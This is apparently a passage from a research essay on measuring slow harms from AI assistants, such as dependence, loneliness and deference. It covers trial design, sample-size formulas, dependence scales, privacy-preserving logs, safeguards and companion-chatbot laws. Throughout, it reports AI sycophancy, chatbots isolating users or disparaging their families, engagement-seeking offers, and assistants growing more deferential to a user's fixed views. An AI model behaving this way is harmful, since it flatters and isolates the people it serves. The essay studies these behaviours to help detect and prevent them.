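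Some precautions are already in use. Akbulut and colleagues first ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, found that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and changed its instructions before the main trial. Afterwards, they told all participants, including those who had dropped out, which version they had been given and offered to delete their data. One participant accepted. In longer trials, researchers should not assign people to a version they expect to be harmful, but they can compare the current product with one they expect to be safer.

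A long trial also needs rules for stopping early. In the four-week British trial, participants could press a "Report Harm" button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, and they used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about sudden harms, but the button works only if people recognise that something is wrong, and someone who is slowly losing touch with her friends may not. Researchers should also decide in advance which changes, such as a given rise in a depression score, will prompt a call from a clinician.

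The trial as a whole also needs limits, and an independent committee to apply them. If the committee tests for harm at five evenly spaced points and uses the ordinary 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Statisticians usually reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. When the outcome is serious harm, the committee may reasonably accept more false alarms so that it can stop the trial sooner.

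The end of a trial can itself be distressing. Participants in the British trial got a long debriefing and information about relationships with AI, but about 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other models. Researchers therefore cannot assume that only users of a warm assistant need support.

Withdrawal is hardest to justify for people who are already dependent, the same people researchers most need to understand through deactivation studies. Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people who were willing to stop, which protected those who could not face it but left them out of the results. A gentler study could recruit people who already want to cut down, arrange other support for them first, and reduce their use in steps. Researchers would randomly assign each person to begin immediately or in two months. Everyone would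 get the help, and the waiting group would provide the comparison, although the results might not apply to dependent users who don't want to stop.

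## How long, how large and how well measured must such a study be?

A randomised trial can compare the right groups and still miss a slow harm. If an assistant made its users lonelier by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the change would be too small to detect after one month. After a year it would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 55th, and after three years to about the 64th. The one-year change is about as large as the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks in the deactivation trial.

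### Comparing two rates of change

Statisticians usually describe such a change by giving each person a straight line:

score at time t = starting level + slope × t + error.

Researchers then compare the average slope among people who use the assistant with the average slope in a control group. For this model, Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give the number of people needed in each group as

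n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²(σ_b² + σ_e²/Σ(t − t̄)²)/Δ².

- Δ is the difference between the two average slopes that the study should be able to detect.
- σ_b is the standard deviation of people's slopes within a group, since some people grow lonelier faster than others whatever they use.
- σ_e is the standard deviation of the error in one measurement, for example because someone slept badly before a survey.
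- t is the time of each measurement and t̄ is the average of those times. Σ(t − t̄)² adds up the squared distances from that average, so it grows quickly as a study gets longer.
- z_α/2 is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ.

Take Δ = 0.01 standard deviations a month, σ_b = 0.04 and σ_e = 0.6. Thirteen monthly measurements, from month 0 to month 12, give Σ(t − t̄)² = 182, so

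n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(0.04² + 0.6²/182)/0.01² ≈ 562 people per group.

If 40% of participants drop out and the analysis includes only those who finish, the study has to recruit 562/0.6 ≈ 937 per group. Someone who leaves after six months has still provided measurements for half of the study, so an analysis that uses every measurement would need fewer than 937.

Five weekly measurements over one month give Σ(t − t̄)² = 0.625. This raises the measurement-error term from 0.002 to 0.576, so the study needs about 91,000 people per group. The number is this large because the groups drift apart by only 0.01 standard deviations in a month, while the typical error in a single answer is 0.6 standard deviations.

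Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, use data on teenagers' tolerance of antisocial behaviour to show that lengthening a study can increase its statistical power. With 238 participants measured five times each, a study would have 31% power if it lasted two years, 61% if it lasted four, and 80% if it lasted eight.

### What a four-week null result rules out

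Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to voice and topic conditions for four weeks, with about 327 people for each of the three ways of talking to the chatbot, and detected no significant effects of these conditions. With the values above and five weekly measurements, a trial of this size would have a 5.3% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations a month, compared with a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there were none.

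The smallest difference such a trial could detect with 80% power is about 0.17 standard deviations a month, which would add up to 2 standard deviations over a year. The null result is therefore useful evidence against large, fast effects but almost no evidence against slow ones. The same applies to the British trial of warm and cold models, where a difference in social health too small to detect was still four times the monthly change in this example.

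### How much depends on the assumed values?

The three values are illustrative, and the required number of people changes a good deal with them.

| Change to the example | People per group, 13 monthly measurements | People per group, 5 weekly measurements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 562 | 90,700 |
| Difference twice as large (Δ = 0.02) | 141 | 22,700 |
| Measurement error halved (σ_e = 0.3) | 329 | 22,900 |
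| Slopes vary twice as much (σ_b = 0.08) | 1,316 | 91,400 |

In every row, the month-long study needs 70 to 160 times as many people, so the case for longer studies does not depend on one favorable choice of numbers.

Asking more often helps less. Asking weekly for a year would reduce the required sample from 562 to 337, and even perfect measurement would still require 252, because people differ in how fast they change. Raudenbush and Liu point out that more measurements raise statistical power only up to a limit, while more participants keep raising it.

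Zhao and Edland warn that slopes may vary more in the treated group, because people respond to treatment differently. That is likely here if an assistant harms a few users and leaves most unharmed. If σ_b were 0.06 among users and 0.04 in the control group, each group would need 719 people. Zhao and Edland recommend trying a range of plausible values. *Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* describes software that can estimate these values from earlier data, so a pilot study of a few months could replace some of the guesses.

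Fitting a straight line also assumes that people change at a steady rate. If they change mostly in the first few weeks and then level off, or show no change until a friendship lapses, an average slope describes the process badly. Researchers should then measure more often early on and compare the groups at dates fixed in advance.

Few existing studies come close to these requirements. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports four surveys over 12 months. In the example, that schedule would need 958 people per group, which is nearly as many as completed all four surveys in the whole study. Zhang and colleagues, who were still collecting answers in May 2026, surveyed Character.AI users only twice. That schedule would need 1,037 people per group, and they had 439 altogether. Two surveys also cannot distinguish a steady change from a sudden one. Half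 of the original participants had already used the app for more than a year, so any early changes in them had probably happened before the first survey.

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed more people (3,533 Japanese adults) but for six months. None of the three studies was a randomised trial, so a larger sample alone would not have shown what caused the change.

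### Measuring dependence

Halving the measurement error in the year-long example reduces the required sample by 233 people per group, so a better questionnaire can help as much as recruiting hundreds more people. One candidate is the LLM-D12, a set of 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 6. Six are about relying on a language model for tasks and decisions (for example, "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy"), and six are about companionship.

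Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, tested the scale on 386 people in Spain and found that its two halves measure related but distinct things, as earlier tests in English and Arabic had. They also reviewed five other scales, most of which come from addiction research and usually combine different kinds of reliance in one score. A person who uses an assistant heavily to work faster may therefore score the same as one who uses it to cope with loneliness.

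These scales have had little testing over time. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest of 55 people after one week, and *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* describes a retest of 100 students after four weeks. A scale can give consistent answers over a week and still be a poor measure of change over a year. The wider research is little help, since most of the 37 studies reviewed in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* questioned people only once, and more than half used college or university students.

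With a planned break, researchers can observe how people manage without their assistant instead of relying on what they predict in a questionnaire. Two accountants may both score 4 out of 6 on the questionnaire, but during a week without the assistant, one asks a colleague to check her letters and sends them on time, while the other postpones 11 emails and keeps trying to open the blocked site. Researchers can count the postponed tasks and the attempts to open the site, note whom each person asked for help, and compare their unaided work with work they did at the start of the study.

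A break may itself weaken the habit, so researchers could save the break for the end of the study or give it to a different randomly chosen part of the group every few months.

### Measuring deference

Nguyen and colleagues explain that research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear threshold for too much deference, which users cross when they accept a wrong output. Researchers can test for this by planting harmless errors, such as a wrong opening time, and correcting them soon afterwards.

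Researchers also need to know how often people accept correct advice, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose a user accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones in January, then 98% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones in December. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 23, so she has become worse at telling good advice from bad. If she instead accepted 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones in December, the gap would still be 50 points and she would only have become more cautious.

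Anyone who learns that researchers have planted an error will start looking for others. One solution is to give each person a single error in a randomly chosen month, so that the group as a whole shows the trend and nobody gets practice. Detecting a fall in the share of errors caught, from 60% in the first month to 50% in the twelfth, would take about

(1.96 + 0.84)²(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/0.1² ≈ 385

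people tested in each of those two months.

The share of advice that people check is a useful second measure, though software can record a click on a source but not a phone call to the tax office. Short diaries could capture some of the checks that software misses. Researchers should also track the assistant's error rate to judge whether fewer checks are justified.

To measure the assistant's deference, researchers could copy it each month, along with the user's current notes, and present the copy with the same dozen mistaken claims. The user would not see any bad advice the copy gave. If the copy corrects ten of the claims in January and four in December, the assistant has become more deferential.

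### Measuring a fixed frame

To measure changes in framing, researchers could periodically ask users to restate the problem. Elena, for instance, would describe her colleague Marcus in her own words every two months, without looking at old chats. Raters who don't know when each description was written would score how certain she sounds, how many other explanations she mentions, and whether she reports what he did or only what he is like.

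Elena's description of Marcus might get harsher because he has started behaving worse. To check, researchers could give the original emails to an assistant with no stored notes and ask how likely it is that he is hostile. If Elena's estimate rises from 60% to 95% while the assistant's rises only from 55% to 60%, the new emails explain little of the change in hers. If both rise to 90%, she may be right.

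The fresh assistant sees only the emails Elena chose to share, and if it runs on the same model as her own, it may make the same mistakes. Using a different model and a few human readers would strengthen the comparison, though the readers will not always agree. Chen found that raters sometimes disagreed about moderately worded replies.

### When a question changes its meaning

A rising score doesn't always mean that the person has changed. Researchers commonly model the answer to one statement as

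answer = ν + λ × dependence,

where λ is how strongly the answer reflects dependence and ν is the part of the answer that does not depend on it. The LLM-D12 includes the statement "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". If it becomes normal to talk about assistants that way, people will agree more readily, and ν will rise even if nobody is more dependent. A rise of 0.6 points on this statement would raise the average of the six companionship statements by 0.1. If the standard deviation of that average is about 1 point, this equals ten months of the slow change in the example.

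Researchers therefore need to test whether ν and λ stay the same from one survey to the next. Published tests have mostly compared groups of people instead. For example, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, gave a five-item scale to 5,855 people and found that it worked the same way for both sexes and for students at different stages of school.

A control group corrects for changes in how people interpret a question if those changes affect everyone equally, but using an assistant may itself change how people interpret it. Researchers can check for this by having participants rate the same fictional user in every survey. If participants call her "very dependent" in January and "fairly normal" in December, their standards have changed.

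Changing a question between surveys makes comparison harder still. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to choose one main reason for using Character.AI, and a year later asked them to rate each reason separately. They could still compare people's free descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots. Among the 331 people who kept using the chatbots, the number whose description suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. But more people listed several uses the second time, so fuller answers may account for some of the rise.

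Repeated questions can change people as well. Someone who has to report every week how lonely she feels may start to notice it, or may call a friend. Raudenbush and Liu mention the burden of frequent measurement and the training it can give. A trial could measure this effect by questioning a random subset of each group only at the beginning and the end, then comparing their final answers with everyone else's.

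### Conversation logs and who controls them

Logs let researchers see what people did without having to ask them, but companies hold most of these logs. Outside researchers may not know when the product changed. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its models or moderation during their study, so they could not assess how any changes affected users. A provider could help a great deal just by publishing the dates of changes to its models and memory.

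Users can also donate their own histories, though many don't. Of the 303 people surveyed for the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used, 167 agreed to donate. Of these, 37 sent only screenshots, and just 63 of the other 130 had files with usable dates. A study of change over time could therefore use histories from about one in five of the people surveyed, and those who declined may have had the most private conversations.

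Nguyen and colleagues ran their analysis on open-weight models on their own machines, so no conversation went to an outside AI company. Mitchell and colleagues suggest going further with local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds random noise before it reports anything. For example, the device could report truthfully whether the user shows a sign of dependence with probability 0.75, and report the opposite otherwise. If 2% of users show the sign, the share of "yes" reports will be

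0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%.

Researchers can estimate the true rate of 2% from the reported rate of 26% without knowing which reports are true, but they need about 39 times as many users for the same precision. That is feasible for a company with millions of users, but not for a trial with 562 people per group.

Language models can label far more messages than people can, with moderate accuracy. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, GPT-4.1's agreement with two human raters averaged κ = 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues had people check 30 of their model's labels, too few to show whether the model was equally accurate in both surveys.

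Measurement errors that change over time are especially harmful to a long study. Suppose 5% of messages show dependence throughout the year, and the model used to classify them detects 80% of those. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other messages in January and 10% in December, perhaps because users now write longer ones, the measured rate rises from 8.75% to 13.5% although the true rate is unchanged. To prevent this, researchers can use one version of the model throughout, give it messages from all months in random order without dates, and have people check a sample from each period.

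Even a perfectly accurate label describes only what someone wrote. Mitchell and colleagues note that a person who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it.

### People who leave the study

Recruiting 937 people instead of 562 makes up for the number who drop out, but it does not correct for differences between those who stay and those who leave. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the odds of answering the second survey were 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of use at the start, and 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of well-being. Much of the loss was also avoidable. About 60% of the original participants could no longer be contacted because they had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them, and a second contact address would have helped.

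Researchers can correct for differences they recorded by giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave. Imagine 500 heavy users, of whom 20% come to harm, and 500 light users, of whom 5% do, so that the true rate is 12.5%. Half of the heavy users and 80% of the light users return. Among those who return, the rate is

(50 + 20)/(250 + 400) ≈ 10.8%.

Counting each heavy user twice and each light user 1.25 times brings the estimate back to 12.5%.

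This works only if the heavy users who return are like those who don't. If just 30 of the 100 harmed heavy users return, along with 220 of the 400 unharmed ones, the same weights give 8.5%. Researchers could not detect the mistake from the returned surveys. They can report how the result changes under different assumptions about the missing people. Better still, they can put substantial effort and money into reaching a random sample of those who left.

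### Rare harms and early warnings

An average can barely change while a few people are badly hurt. If one user in 1,000 gets worse by 3 standard deviations and the rest do not change, the average moves by only 0.003 standard deviations. Counting cases is a better way to detect such harm, but it takes far more people. When a study finds no cases among n participants, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a study of 562 people, that is 0.53%, or 530,000 people for every 100 million users. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 with 80% power, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group.

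Researchers can study rarer harms by starting with people who have already experienced them. They could compare past assistant use between 200 people hospitalized for a first psychotic episode and 800 similar people who were not. This would supply the comparison group that was missing from the logs of 19 people who reported delusions. The results would still need careful interpretation, because early illness may itself lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night.

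An early-warning threshold is meant to flag users before the harm to them is severe. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* offers a simple version, tested on 24 students over ten daily sessions. It defines a "crash" as a change between two sessions that is more than one standard deviation below the average change. Crashes made up 9–17% of changes, depending on the measure. But about 16% of values in any normal distribution lie that far below the average, so the threshold identifies unusually large drops, which aren't necessarily harmful. More promisingly, gradual shifts in a person's behaviour over earlier sessions predicted some crashes better than their behaviour during the crash itself.

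A monthly check would also produce many false alarms. If a score counts as a warning when it is at least two standard errors worse than the person's usual level, about 2.3% of people with no real change will trigger a warning in any month, and 24% at least once in a year. Requiring two warnings in a row lowers the yearly figure to about 0.6%, but a real decline then takes another month to detect.

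## Which safeguards fit these risks, and is there evidence that they work?

An early warning is useful only if someone can act on it, and the right action depends on what is going wrong. Suppose an assistant reminds users to take a break after three hours of continuous use. The widower who talks to it for half an hour every evening would spend about 180 hours a year with it and never see the reminder. Elena can read and correct all of her assistant's notes, but she will leave "hostile colleague" unchanged because she believes it.

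| Safeguard | What it should interrupt | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging other support | Loss of contact with other people | People who gave up AI for two weeks saw others more |
| Teaching instead of doing | Skills fading for want of practice | A guiding tutor largely prevented the loss in a school experiment |
| Disagreeing early | Framing, the assistant's deference | Trials of more and less flattering models |
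| Memory that users can correct | Errors carried between sessions | Stored profiles changed several models' advice |
| Expiry dates for stored judgements | Framing | Deleting old turns removed a model's fixed stance |
| A second answer without the history | Framing, deference on both sides | Several models answered differently without a profile |
| Break reminders | Very long sessions | Minutes of use per day did not predict who gained from stopping |
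| Review by an outsider | Framing, the user's deference | New doctors in Denmark treated illnesses the old ones had missed |
| Notice before retiring a model | Distress at losing one assistant | Two withdrawals of GPT-4o, too different to compare |
| Portable data | Lock-in | Economic theory |

The evidence is strongest for teaching and for less flattering replies, because researchers gave people different versions and compared the results. For most other safeguards, the evidence shows that the problem exists or that stored text matters, which is a reason to try them but doesn't show that they work.

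### What the assistant can do

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules on reliance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

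OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". It also tells the assistant to help people find their own way instead of deciding for them. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the approved reply leaves the decision to her and suggests thinking back to when her feelings began to change.

These standards can give different answers. Suppose a man decides, after careful thought, that he prefers an assistant's company to his neighbours'. His reliance could pass Anthropic's test, although the company also asks Claude to consider his long-term flourishing. It could fail OpenAI's, and he could not opt out, because OpenAI gives the rule its highest level of authority, which neither users nor developers can override. Both tests are hard to apply in a long relationship. The man's considered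 view may be a product of the relationship, as Bob's was after his conversion, and one conversation will seldom show whether he still wants to see other people.

The *Model Spec* illustrates its rule with short exchanges. In one, a user feels lonely one evening, and the approved reply includes "I'm here if you'd like to talk". *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes very similar words among its examples of chatbots isolating users, though its worst cases go on to disparage the user's family or friends. The offer is kind on one lonely evening, but if the widower gets it on 300 evenings and the assistant never asks whether he has called his daughter, the rule has failed even though each reply follows the example. To do better, the assistant needs to remember the earlier evenings, so some safeguards depend on the same memory that creates other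 risks.

Hiniker and colleagues also found that ChatGPT and Claude often praise a request, answer it, and then offer something more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. They don't report how often this happens, and an extra offer can be useful. OpenAI promises, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but the company decides which time is beneficial.

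In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI committed to adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* concentrates on suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy. Such tests can show whether a model gives the intended reply in a prepared conversation, including a long one. A company has to track what its users do afterward to learn whether that reply leads anyone to call a friend.

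Disagreement is probably most useful early, since Elena would have been far easier to persuade in her first week than after ten echoes. An assistant could ask "What did he write?" once, when the software is about to save a description of somebody, because challenging every premise would be exhausting. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August update to the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle unsupported premises, which could help with this.

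Users may not choose the less flattering assistant. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which people found sycophantic replies more trustworthy and were more likely to return for similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise.

Teaching has a similar problem, because almost anyone with a midnight deadline would rather have the answer than a lesson. A user could choose in advance, when not under pressure, which tasks to get taught and which to hand over. Priya might ask for hints when she needs a spreadsheet formula but have the assistant write her routine emails in full. The assistant also wouldn't have to guess which skills she wants to keep.

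### What the product can do

Letting users read and correct their stored notes works well for plain errors, such as an old address or a medicine they no longer take. It works badly for a mistaken view that the user and assistant share, because the user is unlikely to see it as an error.

Expiry dates could help with that. A stored judgement might lapse after 90 days unless a new incident supports it. The assistant's own repetitions of the judgement must not count as incidents, or they would keep renewing it. The dated record of what happened would stay, in case Marcus really is bullying Elena.

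An assistant could also answer an important question twice, once with the history and once without, and show both answers when they conflict. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with and without a memory profile would have conflicted on at least 45% of the questions. A second answer would have added much less for GPT 5.1, where the profile made no significant difference.

A second answer can offer a fresh view, as a new doctor might, but it may also miss an allergy or a previous miscarriage. The software could keep such facts and leave out only the judgements. Even then, Elena might prefer the answer that uses the assistant's saved information about Marcus. Both answers also come from the same model, so they may contain the same mistake.

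Another option is to watch for signs of dependence and respond in steps. Nguyen and colleagues studied message histories from companion apps and found that 9.8% of users' messages showed at least one of the 14 behaviours they linked to overreliance. They argue that companies should respond to patterns that recur and combine, not to single messages. The assistant might first ask how the user's week has been, and suggest talking to someone they trust only after several weeks of warning signs.

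This only works if software reads people's most intimate conversations and scores them over months. Some users would stop confiding in the assistant, or move to one that doesn't monitor them. Analysing messages on the user's own device and showing the result only to them would reduce the intrusion, but not the false alarms, which outnumbered correct ones by about four to one in the earlier example.

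### What the law requires

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots by the middle of 2026. California's was the first aimed at protecting minors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", but its main duties apply within a single conversation. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours in a continuing conversation to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, a number that does not measure dependence.

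An earlier draft more directly addressed how dependence might develop, through two requirements that the final law omits. According to a California Assembly analysis, operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. They would also have had to remind all users, not just minors, every three hours that the chatbot was artificial.

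California went further with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported and Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

Oregon and Washington passed laws in March that also cover engagement optimisation and design (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon's law requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Washington's law restricts practices such as building romantic bonds with minors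 or presenting a purchase to them as necessary to keep the relationship going (IAPP, *A view from DC*).

China's internet regulator published broader draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules would require providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, assess how dependent users have become, and intervene in serious cases.

| Duty | Where | What it concerns |
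|---|---|---|
| Refer suicidal users to crisis services | All the states MultiState counts | A single conversation |
| Three-hourly reminders for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | One long session |
| Three-hourly reminders for minors | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | One long session |
| Reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington | One long session |
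| Alert parents to a threat of self-harm | California (SB 1119) | A single conversation |
| Time limits for minors | California (SB 1119) | Time spent talking |
| No simulated emotional dependence with minors | Oregon | Prolonged use |
| Limits on manipulative engagement with minors | Washington | Prolonged use |
| Assess dependence and intervene | China (2025 draft) | Prolonged use |

A reminder may help someone who has been typing all night, when the assistant's safeguards may also be weakening, but it is poorly suited to long relationships. Even the heaviest user in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day. In the deactivation trial, the benefit of stopping was associated with how long people had been users, not with how many minutes they spent each day.

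Reminders that a chatbot is not human are meant to prevent deception, but few regular users are deceived. Hiniker and colleagues note that people insist they already know this but respond to chatbots socially anyway. A notice that interrupts the widower while he is talking about his wife could hurt him without telling him anything new. If notices appear often enough, people may also dismiss them without reading, as many testers of Claude Code came to do with permission requests.

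The state laws may also miss many of the relationships that matter. According to MultiState, most of them exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, including productivity tools and virtual assistants. But in the deactivation trial, a break from AI reduced loneliness even though few participants were looking for a companion. California's exemption is narrower and covers only bots used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

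### Adults who value the relationship

Some adults know the risks and want the relationship anyway. For the woman who credited her AI partner with helping to keep her alive, a one-hour daily limit might take away support she couldn't easily replace. Anthropic's constitution describes flattery and isolation as corrosive, but it also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

Someone who favours limits could argue that the relationship may have created her wish to continue it. But marriages and religions also shape what people want, and we don't usually let companies override those choices. The argument is a good reason to give people information and regular chances to reconsider. It is a weaker reason to cut them off, especially since the average harms in the trials were small and a strict limit would affect many people who were doing well.

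For adults, the better safeguards are therefore those they can decline, such as a second answer or a limit they set for themselves. Firmer rules are easier to justify for children, or when someone is in immediate danger. Age checks make this distinction hard to apply. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Adults may have to prove their age or accept the limits meant for minors.

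### What institutions outside the conversation can do

If a company gives notice before it retires a model, people have time to save their work, look for a replacement and say goodbye. Two weeks may be enough for a translator to train another assistant, but may be too short for someone who has talked to the same model every night for three years. A company could keep the old model available for longer to its long-standing users, much as employers in many countries must give long-serving staff longer notice.

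Portable data makes it easier to switch assistants, but an import tool may also transfer judgements such as "hostile colleague" to the next one. If exports listed judgements separately from facts, users could leave the judgements behind.

Hiniker and colleagues suggest giving each user a team of chatbots, a "hive mind", so that no single one becomes irreplaceable. They offer this for discussion and have not tested it. It resembles the group practices in Sweden, where patients who already saw several doctors coped well when one left. But a team of chatbots would remove the consistent manner that some people value most. The trial described earlier, which compares one continuing assistant with one whose name and manner change every week, would show what users gain and lose.

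A friend or professional could also occasionally review the stored notes. They would have knowledge that the assistant lacks, but the notes may contain things the user has told nobody else, so the user should choose which notes to share.

### A quarterly review of stored memory

A short review every three months could combine several of these safeguards. Suppose the shopkeeper has used his assistant for two years and it holds 40 notes about him. The software sets aside the 37 that are plain facts and preferences, such as his tax deadlines and the names of his suppliers. The other three are judgements, and for each one the software shows him the original evidence and how often the assistant has repeated the claim since.

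| Stored note | What it is based on | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| "Dislikes being second-guessed" | He dismissed three spending warnings in May | "Dismissed three spending warnings in May, but wants to hear about large overspends" |
| "Main supplier is unreliable" | One late delivery, which the assistant has mentioned nine times | "One late delivery, 4 February" |
| "Bad with figures" | A remark after a long day | Deleted |

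He might approve all three judgements just because he agrees with them. So the assistant also answers one current question, such as whether to change supplier, with and without the judgements, and shows him both answers. If he wants, his accountant can look at the note about spending.

To test the review, a company could recruit volunteers with at least a year of history. It would randomly assign half of them to the review and half to spend the same ten minutes checking plain facts, because any prompt to look at stored notes might make people more careful. After a year, researchers would give a copy of each person's assistant one mistaken claim that fits the person's notes. They would do this just before the next review, when any benefit should be weakest. If the copies corrected 60% of the claims in the comparison group, detecting a rise to 70% with 80% power would take about

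(1.96 + 0.84)²(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.1² ≈ 353

people per group.

That result would show that the notes had improved, but the review is supposed to help the user. People in the review group should also catch more planted errors and change their minds more readily when new evidence contradicts a stored judgement, without finding the assistant less useful for everyday work. If only the copies improved, the review would have corrected the assistant's deference without changing the user's habits. If the gains appeared after each review but disappeared before the next, expiry dates would probably work better than a quarterly review.
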